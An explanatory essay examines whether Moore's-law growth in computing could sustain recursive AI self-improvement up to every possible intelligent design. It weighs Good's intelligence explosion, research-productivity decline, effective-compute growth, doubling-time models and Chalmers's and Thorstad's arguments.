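# Could Moore's-law growth in computing carry a self-improving AI through every possible intelligent design?

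## The claim and the assumptions it rests on

In artificial intelligence (AI), self-improvement means that AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems. A single program might rewrite itself, or a large number of programs might build their successors. Some forecasts of self-improvement are based on the pace of progress in computer chips, which for decades doubled their number of transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) about every two years. The most ambitious claim is that an AI, once people had built it, would keep improving its own hardware and software about as steadily as chips improved, until it had passed through every possible design for an intelligent system.

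A good deal of AI forecasting depends on how much of this is true. If growth of that kind continues to the end, a forecaster can calculate AI's progress from only the date when AI takes over the research and the length of each doubling, and that progress ends at the best mind that could exist. If growth stalls early, the same starting date might lead to machines only somewhat better than the engineers they replaced. Growth could also stop between these extremes, for example at machines that far exceed human ability but have explored almost none of the possible designs.

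### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that machines could take over their own improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. He gave no blueprint for building one, but argued that one would lead to more. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that people would not need to invent anything after the first such machine.

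Good's argument does not depend on chips improving at any particular rate. Good said at the start that the paper would make no reference to transistors, and wrote of the machines that would come after the first one, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Good did discuss hardware, and thought that computers might send pulses a million times as fast as the brain does, but that an ultraintelligent machine would probably still have to do a vast number of things in parallel. If the argument works at all, it could work even if chips stopped improving, as long as better designers kept finding better programs.

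Good's argument also falls well short of the full claim. A machine could leave human intelligence "far behind" after trying only a small fraction of the possible designs. Good gave better-than-even odds that the first such machine would arrive within the twentieth century, and it did not. That counts against his timing but not much against his argument, which doesn't depend on the starting year.

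### Moore's law and how it came in

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It began with Moore (1965), *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, which pointed out that at any stage of the technology, some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. Adding components spreads the cost of the chip and its package over more parts, but beyond that number too many chips come out faulty. In 1965 the cheapest number was about 50 and had been doubling roughly every year. Moore, who then ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975. The forecast extended a line through five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965: "Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated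 Circuits*.

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, predicted that the growth would slow. *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore 1975) breaks the growth since 1959, about 65,000-fold, into its sources. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely. Together these account for a factor of 640, which leaves a factor of about 100. Moore credited the remainder to "circuit and device cleverness", by which engineers had found layouts that gave more of the surface to working components and less to the gaps and wiring between them. Chips could keep getting larger and lines finer for years, but Moore expected at most another factor of four from better layouts, because a layout can't use more than the whole surface. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

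Ingenuity in design, which an AI designer would presumably supply, had contributed more than either of the other sources, and it was the one that reached its limit. This is a single narrow case, and designers may find other places to be clever, but it shows that a smooth curve can depend on sources that run out at different times. Mollick (2006) finds it odd that the industry praises the law as "the only stable ruler" when its record includes this revision after only ten years.

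Moore-style growth is growth with a constant doubling time. Any quantity that starts at C and doubles every T years reaches C × 2^(t/T) after t years. If it doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in ten years, about a thousandfold in twenty and about a millionfold in forty.

Writers have connected this curve to Good's argument in several ways. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* uses it to estimate when machines will have the raw power to match a human intellect. The paper estimates how much computing the human brain does, then extends the trend in processor speed from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 (1.5 trillion operations a second) until it reaches that level. This gives a possible starting date for Good's process but doesn't describe what happens afterwards. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) does address what happens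 afterwards, and treats Moore's law as the best historical analogy for exponential growth in machine intelligence. It also warns that exponential growth need not feel like an explosion, since a savings account that pays 1% interest grows exponentially too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, connected the two ideas most closely. He begins his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity* by asking what happens when AIs running on computers do the research that speeds computers up. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes the opening lines, which restate a doubling every two years as a doubling every two years of work, and then every two "subjective years". A subjective year is a year as the researcher experiences it, so an AI whose computer has doubled in speed gets through one in six months. If the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third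 takes six months, and so on. The total never exceeds 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, so on paper the speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year.

This is no longer Moore-style growth, since the doubling time keeps shrinking. Yudkowsky (1998) did not stand by it as a forecast; in the mailing-list post *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, he explained that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback, and that nothing justified continuing a doubling time (eighteen months, in that post) forever. He also thought the scenario was pessimistic in one respect, because it counted gains in speed but ignored gains in intelligence.

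### Designs, and Havel's intelligence space

A design here is a full specification of an intelligent system, meaning its program and, where it matters, its hardware. The design space that a self-improving AI would have to cross is the set of all possible designs. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats minds as programs. A program is a string of binary digits, so every mind corresponds to a whole number, and there are infinitely many minds.

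A list of numbers shows little about which designs are better, or what it would mean for a machine to move from one to another. Ivan Havel offers a more helpful picture in *On the Way to Intelligence Singularity* (2013), a chapter in Kelemen, Romportl and Zackova's *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*. He imagines an "intelligence space" with one axis for every conceivable ability, including those nobody has discovered yet. Some axes have a numerical scale, others only rank weaker against stronger, and a few have just two values, present or absent. Every intelligence, whether of a person, a machine or a network, is a single point whose coordinates record how much of each ability it has. A pocket calculator would be far out on the arithmetic axis and at zero on nearly all the others.

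Points further from the origin represent more ability. Havel calls the mix of abilities a profile and pictures it as a direction in the space. The distance between two points measures how far one intelligence is ahead of the other only when the points lie in roughly the same direction. If one person excels at precise logic but has little imagination, and another is the reverse, neither is simply more intelligent. Havel stresses that all of this is a metaphor, not a mathematical model.

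Havel's intelligence space also differs somewhat from the design space, because each point represents what a system can do, not how it is built. Two programs that work in completely different ways could have the same abilities and so share a point. A machine that reached that point would have tried one of the designs that lead there, and perhaps not the safest or the cheapest to build.

Havel discusses both Moore's law and a space of possible intelligences in this chapter, but he does not claim that Moore's-law growth would carry an AI through the whole space. He mentions Moore's law as the inspiration people usually cite for the idea of a technological singularity, a moment when accelerating technology goes beyond anything that present concepts can describe. In his space, a growing intelligence is a single point moving away from the origin. Its path can bend as its profile changes, or turn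 into a new dimension when the machine gains a new skill. However fast the point moves, it still follows a single path and leaves the regions on either side unvisited.

Havel counts exponential growth as an explosion, because its speed keeps increasing, but not as a singularity, because an exponential curve has a finite value at every date. Only a steeper curve, such as a hyperbola, becomes infinite in finite time, as Yudkowsky's shrinking doublings do. Of the futures he considers, Havel thinks the most likely is one with no singularity, in which growth is too slow from the start or slows down after an explosive beginning.

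Yampolskiy comes closer to describing a machine that covers every possible mind. His procedure counts up through the whole numbers, checks whether each one encodes a mind, and keeps those that do, so it eventually finds every mind. But it doesn't improve anything, and there is no limit on how long it may take. Yampolskiy considers such brute force infeasible for most problems on machines with real limits, and he expects a self-improving mind to find fewer improvements left after each generation. The full claim combines Good's feedback, Moore's pace and a space of designs, and none of these writers put the three together in that form.

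### Four assumptions and two readings

Taken apart, the claim comes to four assumptions.

1. Hardware and software keep improving at a steady rate once AI does the work. Moore's law is a record of what people and their factories achieved, and even that record contains a halving of the rate within ten years.
2. More computing yields better designers. Faster chips have to turn into a greater ability to design the next system, and Havel doubts that a better maker always makes better things: a better clockmaker, he points out, may not make better clocks.
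3. Resources last. Havel compares the intelligence explosion to an amplifier whose output goes back into its input. In theory the signal grows without limit, while real amplifiers overload or overheat.
4. The space can be searched to the end. The machine must be able to try every design, or to rule out in bulk the ones it does not try, and it needs some way to tell which of two designs is better.

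The claim arguably rests on a fifth assumption, that a machine able to improve itself would do so. Havel regards this as the most important issue, and complains that researchers overlook the difference between having an ability and using it. It seems fair to grant this assumption when asking how far growth could go, if only because people could direct the machine to improve itself.

The claim has a strong and a weak reading, which rely on the four assumptions to different degrees. In the strong reading, self-improvement would eventually try, or rule out, every possible intelligent design. In the weak reading, it would reach designs far more capable than humans without trying or ruling out every one.

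| Assumption | What the strong reading needs | What the weak reading needs |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement under AI | Growth that lasts until no design is left | Growth that lasts until machines are far past human ability, at an even or uneven rate |
| More computing yields better designers | True at every level, up to the best possible design | True from about human level to some way beyond it |
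| Resources last | Enough to try or rule out every design | Enough to reach some far better designs |
| The space can be searched to the end | Required | Not required |

Good's conclusion is the weak reading, and so is most of what people fear about an intelligence explosion. There is some precedent for it. The Foresight Institute's *singularity part 5* cites biological evolution and the scientific community as two processes that build on their earlier results and do not seem to slow down as the search space grows. Science keeps up its pace partly by using its own products, such as better instruments and modelling tools. Neither process has come close to searching its whole space, yet evolution has produced eyes and science has produced antibiotics.

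Evidence about one reading therefore may not bear on the other. If a machine outdid every human on every one of Havel's axes, that would not be evidence that it had exhausted the possible designs, or even identified most of them. A proof that no machine could ever search the whole space would not change the likelihood of vastly superhuman AI.

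## What kept Moore's law going, and whether AI could take over the work

Chips are the best evidence for the first assumption, that hardware and software would keep improving at a steady rate once AI did the work. Few technologies have improved so fast for so long. But people produced that improvement at a rising cost, and parts of it have already slowed.

### Reading the curve

The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives two figures for the best chips of their day: 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. The second is about 33 million times the first. Since 2^25 is about 33.6 million, that makes almost exactly 25 doublings in 50 years, or one every two years. As a yearly rate this is 41%, because 1.41 × 1.41 is about 2. (Economists often give the same growth as 35%, using a rate that compounds continuously.)

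The 2022 figure matches Apple's M1 Ultra, which is two chips joined in one package, so one of the 25 doublings came from putting two chips side by side. Counting a single chip gives 24 doublings, one every 25 months. That rate is hardly different, but the example shows how the industry can keep a curve going by changing what it counts as a chip.

Extending the curve just because it has been smooth is also risky. Another 25 doublings would put about four billion billion transistors on a chip, and the first 25 don't guarantee them. Thorstad gives the example of a 1960 model that fitted the accelerating growth of world population and predicted an infinite population by 2026, but growth slowed. To extend Moore's law safely, a forecaster has to know what caused the doublings and whether those causes will last.

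### What drove the doublings, and what has slowed

Moore attributed the growth in components per chip to larger chips, finer lines and cleverer layouts. After 1975, most of the growth came from finer lines. Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, and a long series of inventions in lasers, light-sensitive chemicals and transistor shapes let them print smaller circuits.

For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, worked out in 1974 that if transistors shrink in the right way, each square millimetre of chip uses the same power. Chipmakers could therefore raise the clock speed, the number of steps a chip takes each second, without overheating it. This stopped working in the mid-2000s, and the top clock speeds of desktop processors have less than doubled since. Chipmakers have used the extra transistors mostly to do more things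 at once. For an AI running on such chips, better hardware has therefore mainly meant more copies working in parallel, rather than the faster thinking that Yudkowsky's 1996 scenario depended on.

The cost per transistor is also falling more slowly. Each generation of chips needs more expensive factories, and the price of the most advanced printing machines doubles about every four years. By some industry estimates, the cost of a transistor has barely fallen since the early 2010s. Even so, the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers on how AI might develop beyond human level. Both can be true because designers have learned to get more calculations out of each transistor, for example by building chips that do only the arithmetic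 AI needs. Whether Moore's law is "dead" depends a good deal on which measure a writer means.

Thorstad reported in 2024 that many forecasters expected the law to end within the decade, and that most of the others thought it already had. In 2026 chips are still improving. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's leading chips, is producing its "2-nanometre" generation in volume. One plant had reached 20,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month by July (Sohail 2026, *TSMC’s 2nm Production Is In Full Swing*). Customers had sent TSMC four times as many finished designs as they had for the previous generation at the same stage (Wang 2026, *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm*). The new process accounted for 3% of the company's wafer revenue (MADBOXPC 2026, *TSMC acelera el despliegue de su proceso de 2 nm*). TSMC describes the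 process after that, A14, as another full generation (Schilling, *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund*).

These reports show that progress has not stopped, but not that transistor counts still double every two years. The number of designs measures demand, and "2-nanometre" is a trade name that doesn't match any dimension of the transistor. Since about 2010, the industry has been somewhat slower than the old two-year pace.

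### Eighteen times the researchers

Each doubling also took more work than the one before. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, measured how much more. They start from a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is the growth that one researcher produces. Many economic models treat it as constant. If it were, a team of fixed size could keep the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years indefinitely, and a team twice as large would make it double every year.

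To test this on Moore's law, the economists took the growth rate as a steady 35% a year from 1971. According to the 2017 working-paper version, they measured research effort by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, they used patents to estimate how much of the spending went on chips. They then divided the total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. This gave the number of "effective researchers", or how many highly educated people the money could have hired. The number differs from a headcount because part of the money went on laboratory equipment and materials.

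By 2014 this number had risen 18-fold while the growth rate stayed about the same. Research productivity had therefore fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. If productivity had held steady, the number of transistors on a chip would have been doubling roughly every six weeks in 2014.

The factor of 18 depends on what counts as chip research. The narrowest count gives 8 and the broadest 26. Intel alone gives 347, but it did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects Intel's own growth. Bloom and colleagues also considered whether bigger teams duplicate each other's work. If they halve the growth rate of research effort to allow for this, which they call an extreme adjustment, effort still rises about fourfold. A more serious worry is that they may have missed some early research, which would exaggerate the rise. They tried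 to limit this by including firms that have since faded, such as Fairchild. Any slowing of Moore's law would make the fall in productivity steeper.

Research productivity has also fallen outside the chip industry. In the same study, it fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and it has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s for the American economy as a whole.

Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times, and research effort doubled about four times to keep them doubling. If AI systems replaced today's chip researchers one for one, and their number and ability then stayed the same, progress would slow. To sustain the "steady improvement" in the first assumption, AI would have to supply a research effort that keeps growing.

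Thorstad argues that AI could not escape this decline in research productivity. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easy fish are caught first no matter who is fishing. He grants that AI would cope better with one cause of the decline, the growing amount each researcher has to learn, and that the decline may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond present knowledge. It matters far more over many orders of magnitude of improvement, because a small decline compounds with every round. The strong reading needs more rounds than the weak one, so Bloom's result counts more heavily against it.

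### Copying the researchers

Genewein and colleagues reply that AI could expand research effort much faster than people have. The research effort behind chips took more than four decades to grow 18-fold, partly because people take years to train. Once an AI can do a researcher's job, its owner can run more copies. Genewein and colleagues estimate that running about 20 times as many would take hours if the owner took computers away from other work, or weeks if it had to install new ones. Even without a larger budget, they expect falling costs to allow the same increase in a little over a year. But that estimate assumes total computing grows tenfold a year, which they acknowledge includes growth in spending. With costs falling fourfold a year, their figure for progress without spending growth, it would take about two years.

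This is a strong reply on the supply of thinking. If productivity kept falling with each doubling as it did before 2014, a sudden 18-fold rise in effort would make chips improve 18 times as fast at first. Progress would slow to the old pace only after about 21 more doublings, which would take chips well beyond present technology.

But the 18-fold rise that Bloom and colleagues measured was in spending, part of which went on machines and materials, and copying a program doesn't produce more of those. Genewein and colleagues say that their argument covers only the cognitive part of research, and that artificial researchers would still have to run experiments and collect data. They also expect making better chips to slow any cycle of self-improvement, because it involves physical work that nobody can speed up at will.

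Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the last tenth stays the same, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Suppose that developing a new generation of chips is 90% thinking and 10% waiting for test wafers. A million AI researchers could then cut ten years to one, and a billion could do no better unless they found a way to need fewer test wafers. They might well find one, since a better theory or simulation can replace some experiments, but how far that could go in chipmaking is unknown.

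### What today's growth is made of

AI has progressed much faster than Moore's law in recent years because better chips were not the only source of progress. Researchers combine the sources in a quantity called effective compute, the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new algorithm needs half as much computing for the same result, effective compute doubles without any new chips.

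Genewein and colleagues split the growth of effective compute into three factors. The computing that a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year. Spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the last decade. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, judging by how much computing it takes to match the score of an older program such as AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. Together, these factors give yearly growth of 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25-fold, which they round down to 10.

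| Source of growth | Factor per year | Doubling time | Growth in ten years at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 1.5 | 21 months | 58-fold |
| Spending on hardware | 2.5 | 9 months | 9,500-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 | 8 months | 59,000-fold |
| All three | 11.25 | 3½ months | 32 billion-fold |
| All except spending | 4.5 | 5½ months | 3.4 million-fold |

Only the first row resembles Moore's law. Hardware improvement accounts for about a sixth of the total on a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up.

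The last row shows what would remain if spending stayed level. Genewein and colleagues round it down to 4 and calculate that, at that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. That is still much faster than Moore's law. It may be optimistic, though, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and level spending would leave them with fewer new chips to use.

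All of these figures are uncertain. Some estimates for recent models put algorithmic progress at six-fold a year, which would double the total. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, start instead from the computing used in the largest training runs, which grows about 4.5-fold a year and already combines better chips with bigger budgets. They multiply this by 3 for algorithms and by another 3 for improvements made after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools, to get more than 30-fold a year. The last factor comes from an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic. The totals of 10 and 30 differ partly because they count different things.

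Writers often use "Moore's law" to mean all growth in effective compute, which is the product of computing per dollar, spending and algorithmic efficiency. But effective compute's tenfold yearly growth rests mainly on about ten years of rising budgets and better algorithms, not on the half-century record of chips. At that rate, effective compute grows ten-billion-fold in a decade, which would take about 66 years under Moore's law. If computing per dollar stopped improving tomorrow and the other two factors kept growing at the same rate, effective compute would still grow 7.5-fold a year, so it is also a mistake to conclude that AI must stall because transistors are hard to shrink any further.

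### Engineers with computers from the future

Chip engineers have used computers for decades, so Moore's law might seem to have been a form of self-improvement already. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, tests this with a thought experiment. Suppose Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, or received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes so that they couldn't copy the technology. How much would the pace of Moore's law change?

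Yudkowsky guessed that very little would happen. A doubling time of 18 months might become 17 or 19. He thought computing power was not what held the engineers back, since Intel probably spent far more on salaries and factories than on computing. One reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on a machine from 1998. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old machines together, though he admitted that simulating the physics of new kinds of chip might be harder. Another reader thought the real bottleneck was getting smaller circuits to work reliably.

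Yudkowsky then changed the experiment so that the engineers were programs running on the chips they designed, much like the AI researchers in his 1996 essay. Chips from six doublings ahead would now make them progress 64 times as fast. He did not consider this version realistic either.

As of 2026, chip design is somewhere between the two versions. OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom designed a chip named Jalapeño for running AI models, and OpenAI's models did part of the work. Huxiu, in the Chinese industry analysis *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), reports that the team reached tape-out, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory, in about nine months. It puts the usual design cycle at 18 to 24 months. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, also reports that OpenAI halved the typical development time. In November OpenAI described how its models had improved circuits in Jalapeño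 and said it was applying the same approach to hardware from the chipmaker AMD.

Other companies are selling or building similar tools. Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, has announced a platform with seven specialised AI agents and plans to make it generally available by the end of 2026, according to *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026). The start-up Ricursive Intelligence, founded by two former Google researchers, wants to create a full cycle in which AI designs better chips and those chips are used to build better AI. It has raised $335 million, according to *Silicon Valley wants to build AI that can improve AI* (The Star, 2026).

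Halving the design time is a much bigger effect than one month in eighteen. Yudkowsky's guess was about faster computers, not computers that could do the engineers' work, so this doesn't quite refute it, but it does make his first version a poor description of the present. The evidence is weakened by the fact that nobody designed Jalapeño without AI for comparison, and that much of the information comes from companies with something to sell.

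The savings are also limited if AI replaces only labour. *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*, by Sequoia Capital, an investor in Ricursive, puts the cost of designing a 3-nanometre chip at $600 million to $650 million and attributes 50% to 70% of design costs to human labour. If AI did all of that labour for free, a design would still cost about $180 million to $325 million.

More importantly, Moore's law depends mainly on factories learning to make smaller transistors, while designers arrange transistors that a factory already knows how to make, so faster design does not by itself speed up the doublings. Better arrangements do increase the computing that a dollar buys, but Moore expected in 1975 that this kind of cleverness would run short. In Yudkowsky's second version, the doublings speed up only because he also gives the engineers robots that get faster along with the chips. Real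 wafers still spend about three months in a leading factory, and Jalapeño's nine months ended before this stage began.

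## What happens when the improver is itself improved

Unlike human engineers, an AI that ran on the chips it designed would think faster as the chips got faster, so each improvement could shorten the wait for the next. But improvements also get harder as the easy ones run out, which lengthens the wait. Whether growth speeds up, holds steady or slows down depends on which effect is larger.

### The speed argument

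Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes two ideas that writers often conflate. An intelligence explosion is Good's process, in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones. A speed explosion needs only human-level AI designers whose processors double in speed after every two subjective years of work, even if the designers never become more intelligent. In Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, the intervals between doublings shrink and add up to four calendar years.

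Chalmers traces the speed argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. A speed explosion could happen without an intelligence explosion, and vice versa. If each machine were both twice as fast as its maker and 10% more intelligent, speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level within the four years. Chalmers expects the laws of physics to prevent that, but he thinks speed and intelligence might go far beyond human levels first.

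Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, modelled the number of researchers instead of their speed. He assumed that the price of computing at first halves every four years, and that this rate rises in proportion to the number of computer scientists. A sponsor spends a fixed sum each year on artificial computer scientists. Once there are as many of them as human ones, the price halves in two years instead of four, and the same yearly sum buys still more of them.

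How soon his equations reach infinity depends on the budget. They take about 4½ years if a year's spending at the starting price buys the equivalent of the whole human community of computer scientists. With a tenth of that budget they take about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21½, so a hundredfold cut in the budget makes the wait less than five times as long.

Solomonoff did not expect the infinity. He noted that an infinity in science usually means the equations are no longer valid, and he settled for a hundredfold growth in the research community over the 11 years. He was least confident that the price of computing would keep falling, because the fall had so far needed a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He wrote that for technologies not yet discovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

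### When each doubling takes f times as long

More generally, suppose the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes f times as long as the one before, so halving the wait each time is the case f = 1/2. The nth doubling then takes 2 × f^(n−1) years, and the first n together take 2 × (1 − f^n)/(1 − f) years, or 2n years if f is 1.

| f | The tenth doubling | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Twenty doublings (about a millionfold) |
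|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34 hours | 4.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 0.8 | 3 months | 8.9 years | 9.9 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| 1.2 | 10 years | 52 years | 373 years |

If f is below 1, the total never exceeds 2/(1 − f) years, which is four years when f is 0.5 and ten when f is 0.8. If f is above 1, growth continues but soon becomes very slow.

A simple growth equation shows what determines f:

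growth rate of A = k × A^(a − b)

A is the level of the technology, for example how efficiently AI turns computing into research, and k sets the starting pace. The exponent a measures the gain from better researchers: when A doubles, the researchers' contribution to growth rises by a factor of 2^a. The exponent b measures rising difficulty: when A doubles, the same research effort produces growth that is slower by a factor of 2^b. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(a − b). The time a doubling takes changes by the inverse of that, so

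f = 2^(b − a)

Under the speed argument's assumptions, a is 1 and b is 0, so f is 0.5. If f is 0.8, a exceeds b by about 0.32, and if f is 1.2, b exceeds a by about 0.26.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, derives this equation from a standard economic theory of growth, using different symbols. The amount of AI labour is computing power multiplied by the AI's efficiency, so with a fixed stock of computers, doubling the efficiency doubles the AI labour available for research. In that theory a is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work.

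Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) prove the corresponding threshold in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*. Capability can reach infinity in finite time if its rate of increase grows more than proportionally with capability, which here means that a is greater than b. Capability can't do so if the rate grows proportionally or less and outside resources don't add an unlimited boost. For the speed argument, their formula for the latest possible date gives four years, the same result as the sum.

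Moore-style growth requires f to be exactly 1, which happens only if a and b are equal. Economists call this a knife-edge case. If a exceeds b by just 0.1, ten doublings take 15 years instead of 20, and thirty take 26 instead of 60. If b exceeds a by 0.1, ten doublings take 28 years and thirty take 195. Feedback does not make the two exponents equal, so a forecast of steady doublings under AI needs some other justification.

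The history of chips doesn't show what happens when the improver is itself improved, because the engineers' minds stayed the same. The industry kept the doublings steady by adding research effort, 18-fold by Bloom and colleagues' count. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, suggests that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to meet the industry's expectations of Moore's law. An AI-run industry could also keep to a timetable, but only if its owners chose one.

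A chart by the inventor Ray Kurzweil continued Moore's law unchanged past the point where a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky once asked him why such minds would need as long as human engineers for the next doubling. As Yudkowsky recalls, Kurzweil answered that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the machines got better at improving them, which amounts to setting a equal to b. Yudkowsky saw no reason why this should be true, though he adds that Kurzweil was speaking off the cuff and may have changed his mind since.

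### How short a step can get

With an f of 0.5, the twentieth doubling would take two minutes. A leading chip factory needs about three months to process a wafer, so f can't stay at 0.5 for long, at least for hardware.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* centers on this limit. It calls the time an AI system takes to build a better one the generation time. If the generation time has any minimum, however short, only finitely many generations fit into a finite period. Each adds a finite amount of capability, so capability can't become infinite by any date, however large the gains are. The paper describes a minimum as very likely, because even software needs time for training and testing.

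A minimum makes much less difference to the weak reading. Suppose that f is 0.5 but no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings then take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and each later one takes 3 months. Ten doublings take 5¼ years instead of 4, and twenty take 7¾ years, compared with 40 at the old pace. Growth is exponential again from the fourth doubling on, but at 16-fold a year. The paper's forecast has roughly this shape, with growth that accelerates from human speed to machine speed and later levels off.

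Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor also shows how much timing matters. In the first controlled chain reaction, in December 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly because the reaction depended on the small share of neutrons released after a delay. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had reached a factor of 1.0006 on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

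Growth can also keep accelerating without reaching infinity at any date. If a measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on, each doubling would be quicker than the last. But f would rise towards 1, and the doubling times would add up to an unlimited total. A few months of acceleration therefore don't show where a curve will end.

### Chalmers's argument for superintelligence

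A faster designer isn't necessarily a better one, and Chalmers's main argument concerns intelligence itself. He writes AI for machines of at least human level, AI+ for machines more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for machines as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI, within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, within decades.
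3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, again within decades.

All three hold only "absent defeaters". Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

Chalmers bases his second premise on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible. Neither is copying a brain neuron by neuron, because beyond some point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning does seem extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended forever. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* that this premise needs only a small extension,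 from human level to slightly above it.

The third premise requires a much larger increase in intelligence. It depends on the proportionality thesis, which holds that whenever intelligence rises, the ability to design intelligent systems rises at least in proportion. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, 49 generations multiply intelligence a hundredfold. But the gains might shrink, and Chalmers gives the example of 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. Even if that pattern continued forever, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting point. He came to think that the prospects for a full intelligence explosion may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his article had focused on it.

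The thesis needs to hold for only one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. The argument can also rely on programming ability instead of a single quantity called intelligence, provided that better programmers can build still better ones and that other important abilities rise along with it. This supports the weak reading. Chalmers even allows that some regions of intelligence space may be unreachable by any series of improvements.

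He admits several obstacles. The space might have an upper limit close to human level, or humans might be just short of being able to build something better than themselves, though he finds both unlikely. He takes diminishing returns more seriously. Programming ability might also explode without improving the abilities people care about. He thinks the most likely obstacles are motivational, since people might decide not to build such systems, and the systems might decide not to build successors.

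*The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) answers the worry about diminishing returns by pointing out that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … does. This is true, but the growth can be very slow. If the first generation gains 10%, the second 5%, the third 3.3% and the nth 10%/n, intelligence has no ceiling, but it takes about 620 generations to double and some 60 billion billion to rise a hundredfold.

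The form of Good's argument can't by itself establish an intelligence explosion, because an argument of the same form leads to a "teaching explosion," which nobody expects. A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks offered him this parody. Teaching teachers is itself a kind of teaching, so a teacher better than any today could train even better ones. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the capacity of the brain would limit the gains in any case. AI designers, unlike teachers, can also change the "brain."

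### Thorstad's doubts, and the replies

Thorstad argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion have not supported their assumptions about growth. He considers a long period of accelerating growth an extraordinary prediction, and he places the burden of proof on those who make it. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. He says that a relatively small difference in design ability led Turing to design a computer and the average person to design "nothing of importance".

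Thorstad objects that this is a single moment from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also objects that intelligence is not the same as the ability to design, since many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but far less able to design such a machine. Both objections seem right, and one example could hardly support a thesis about dozens of generations.

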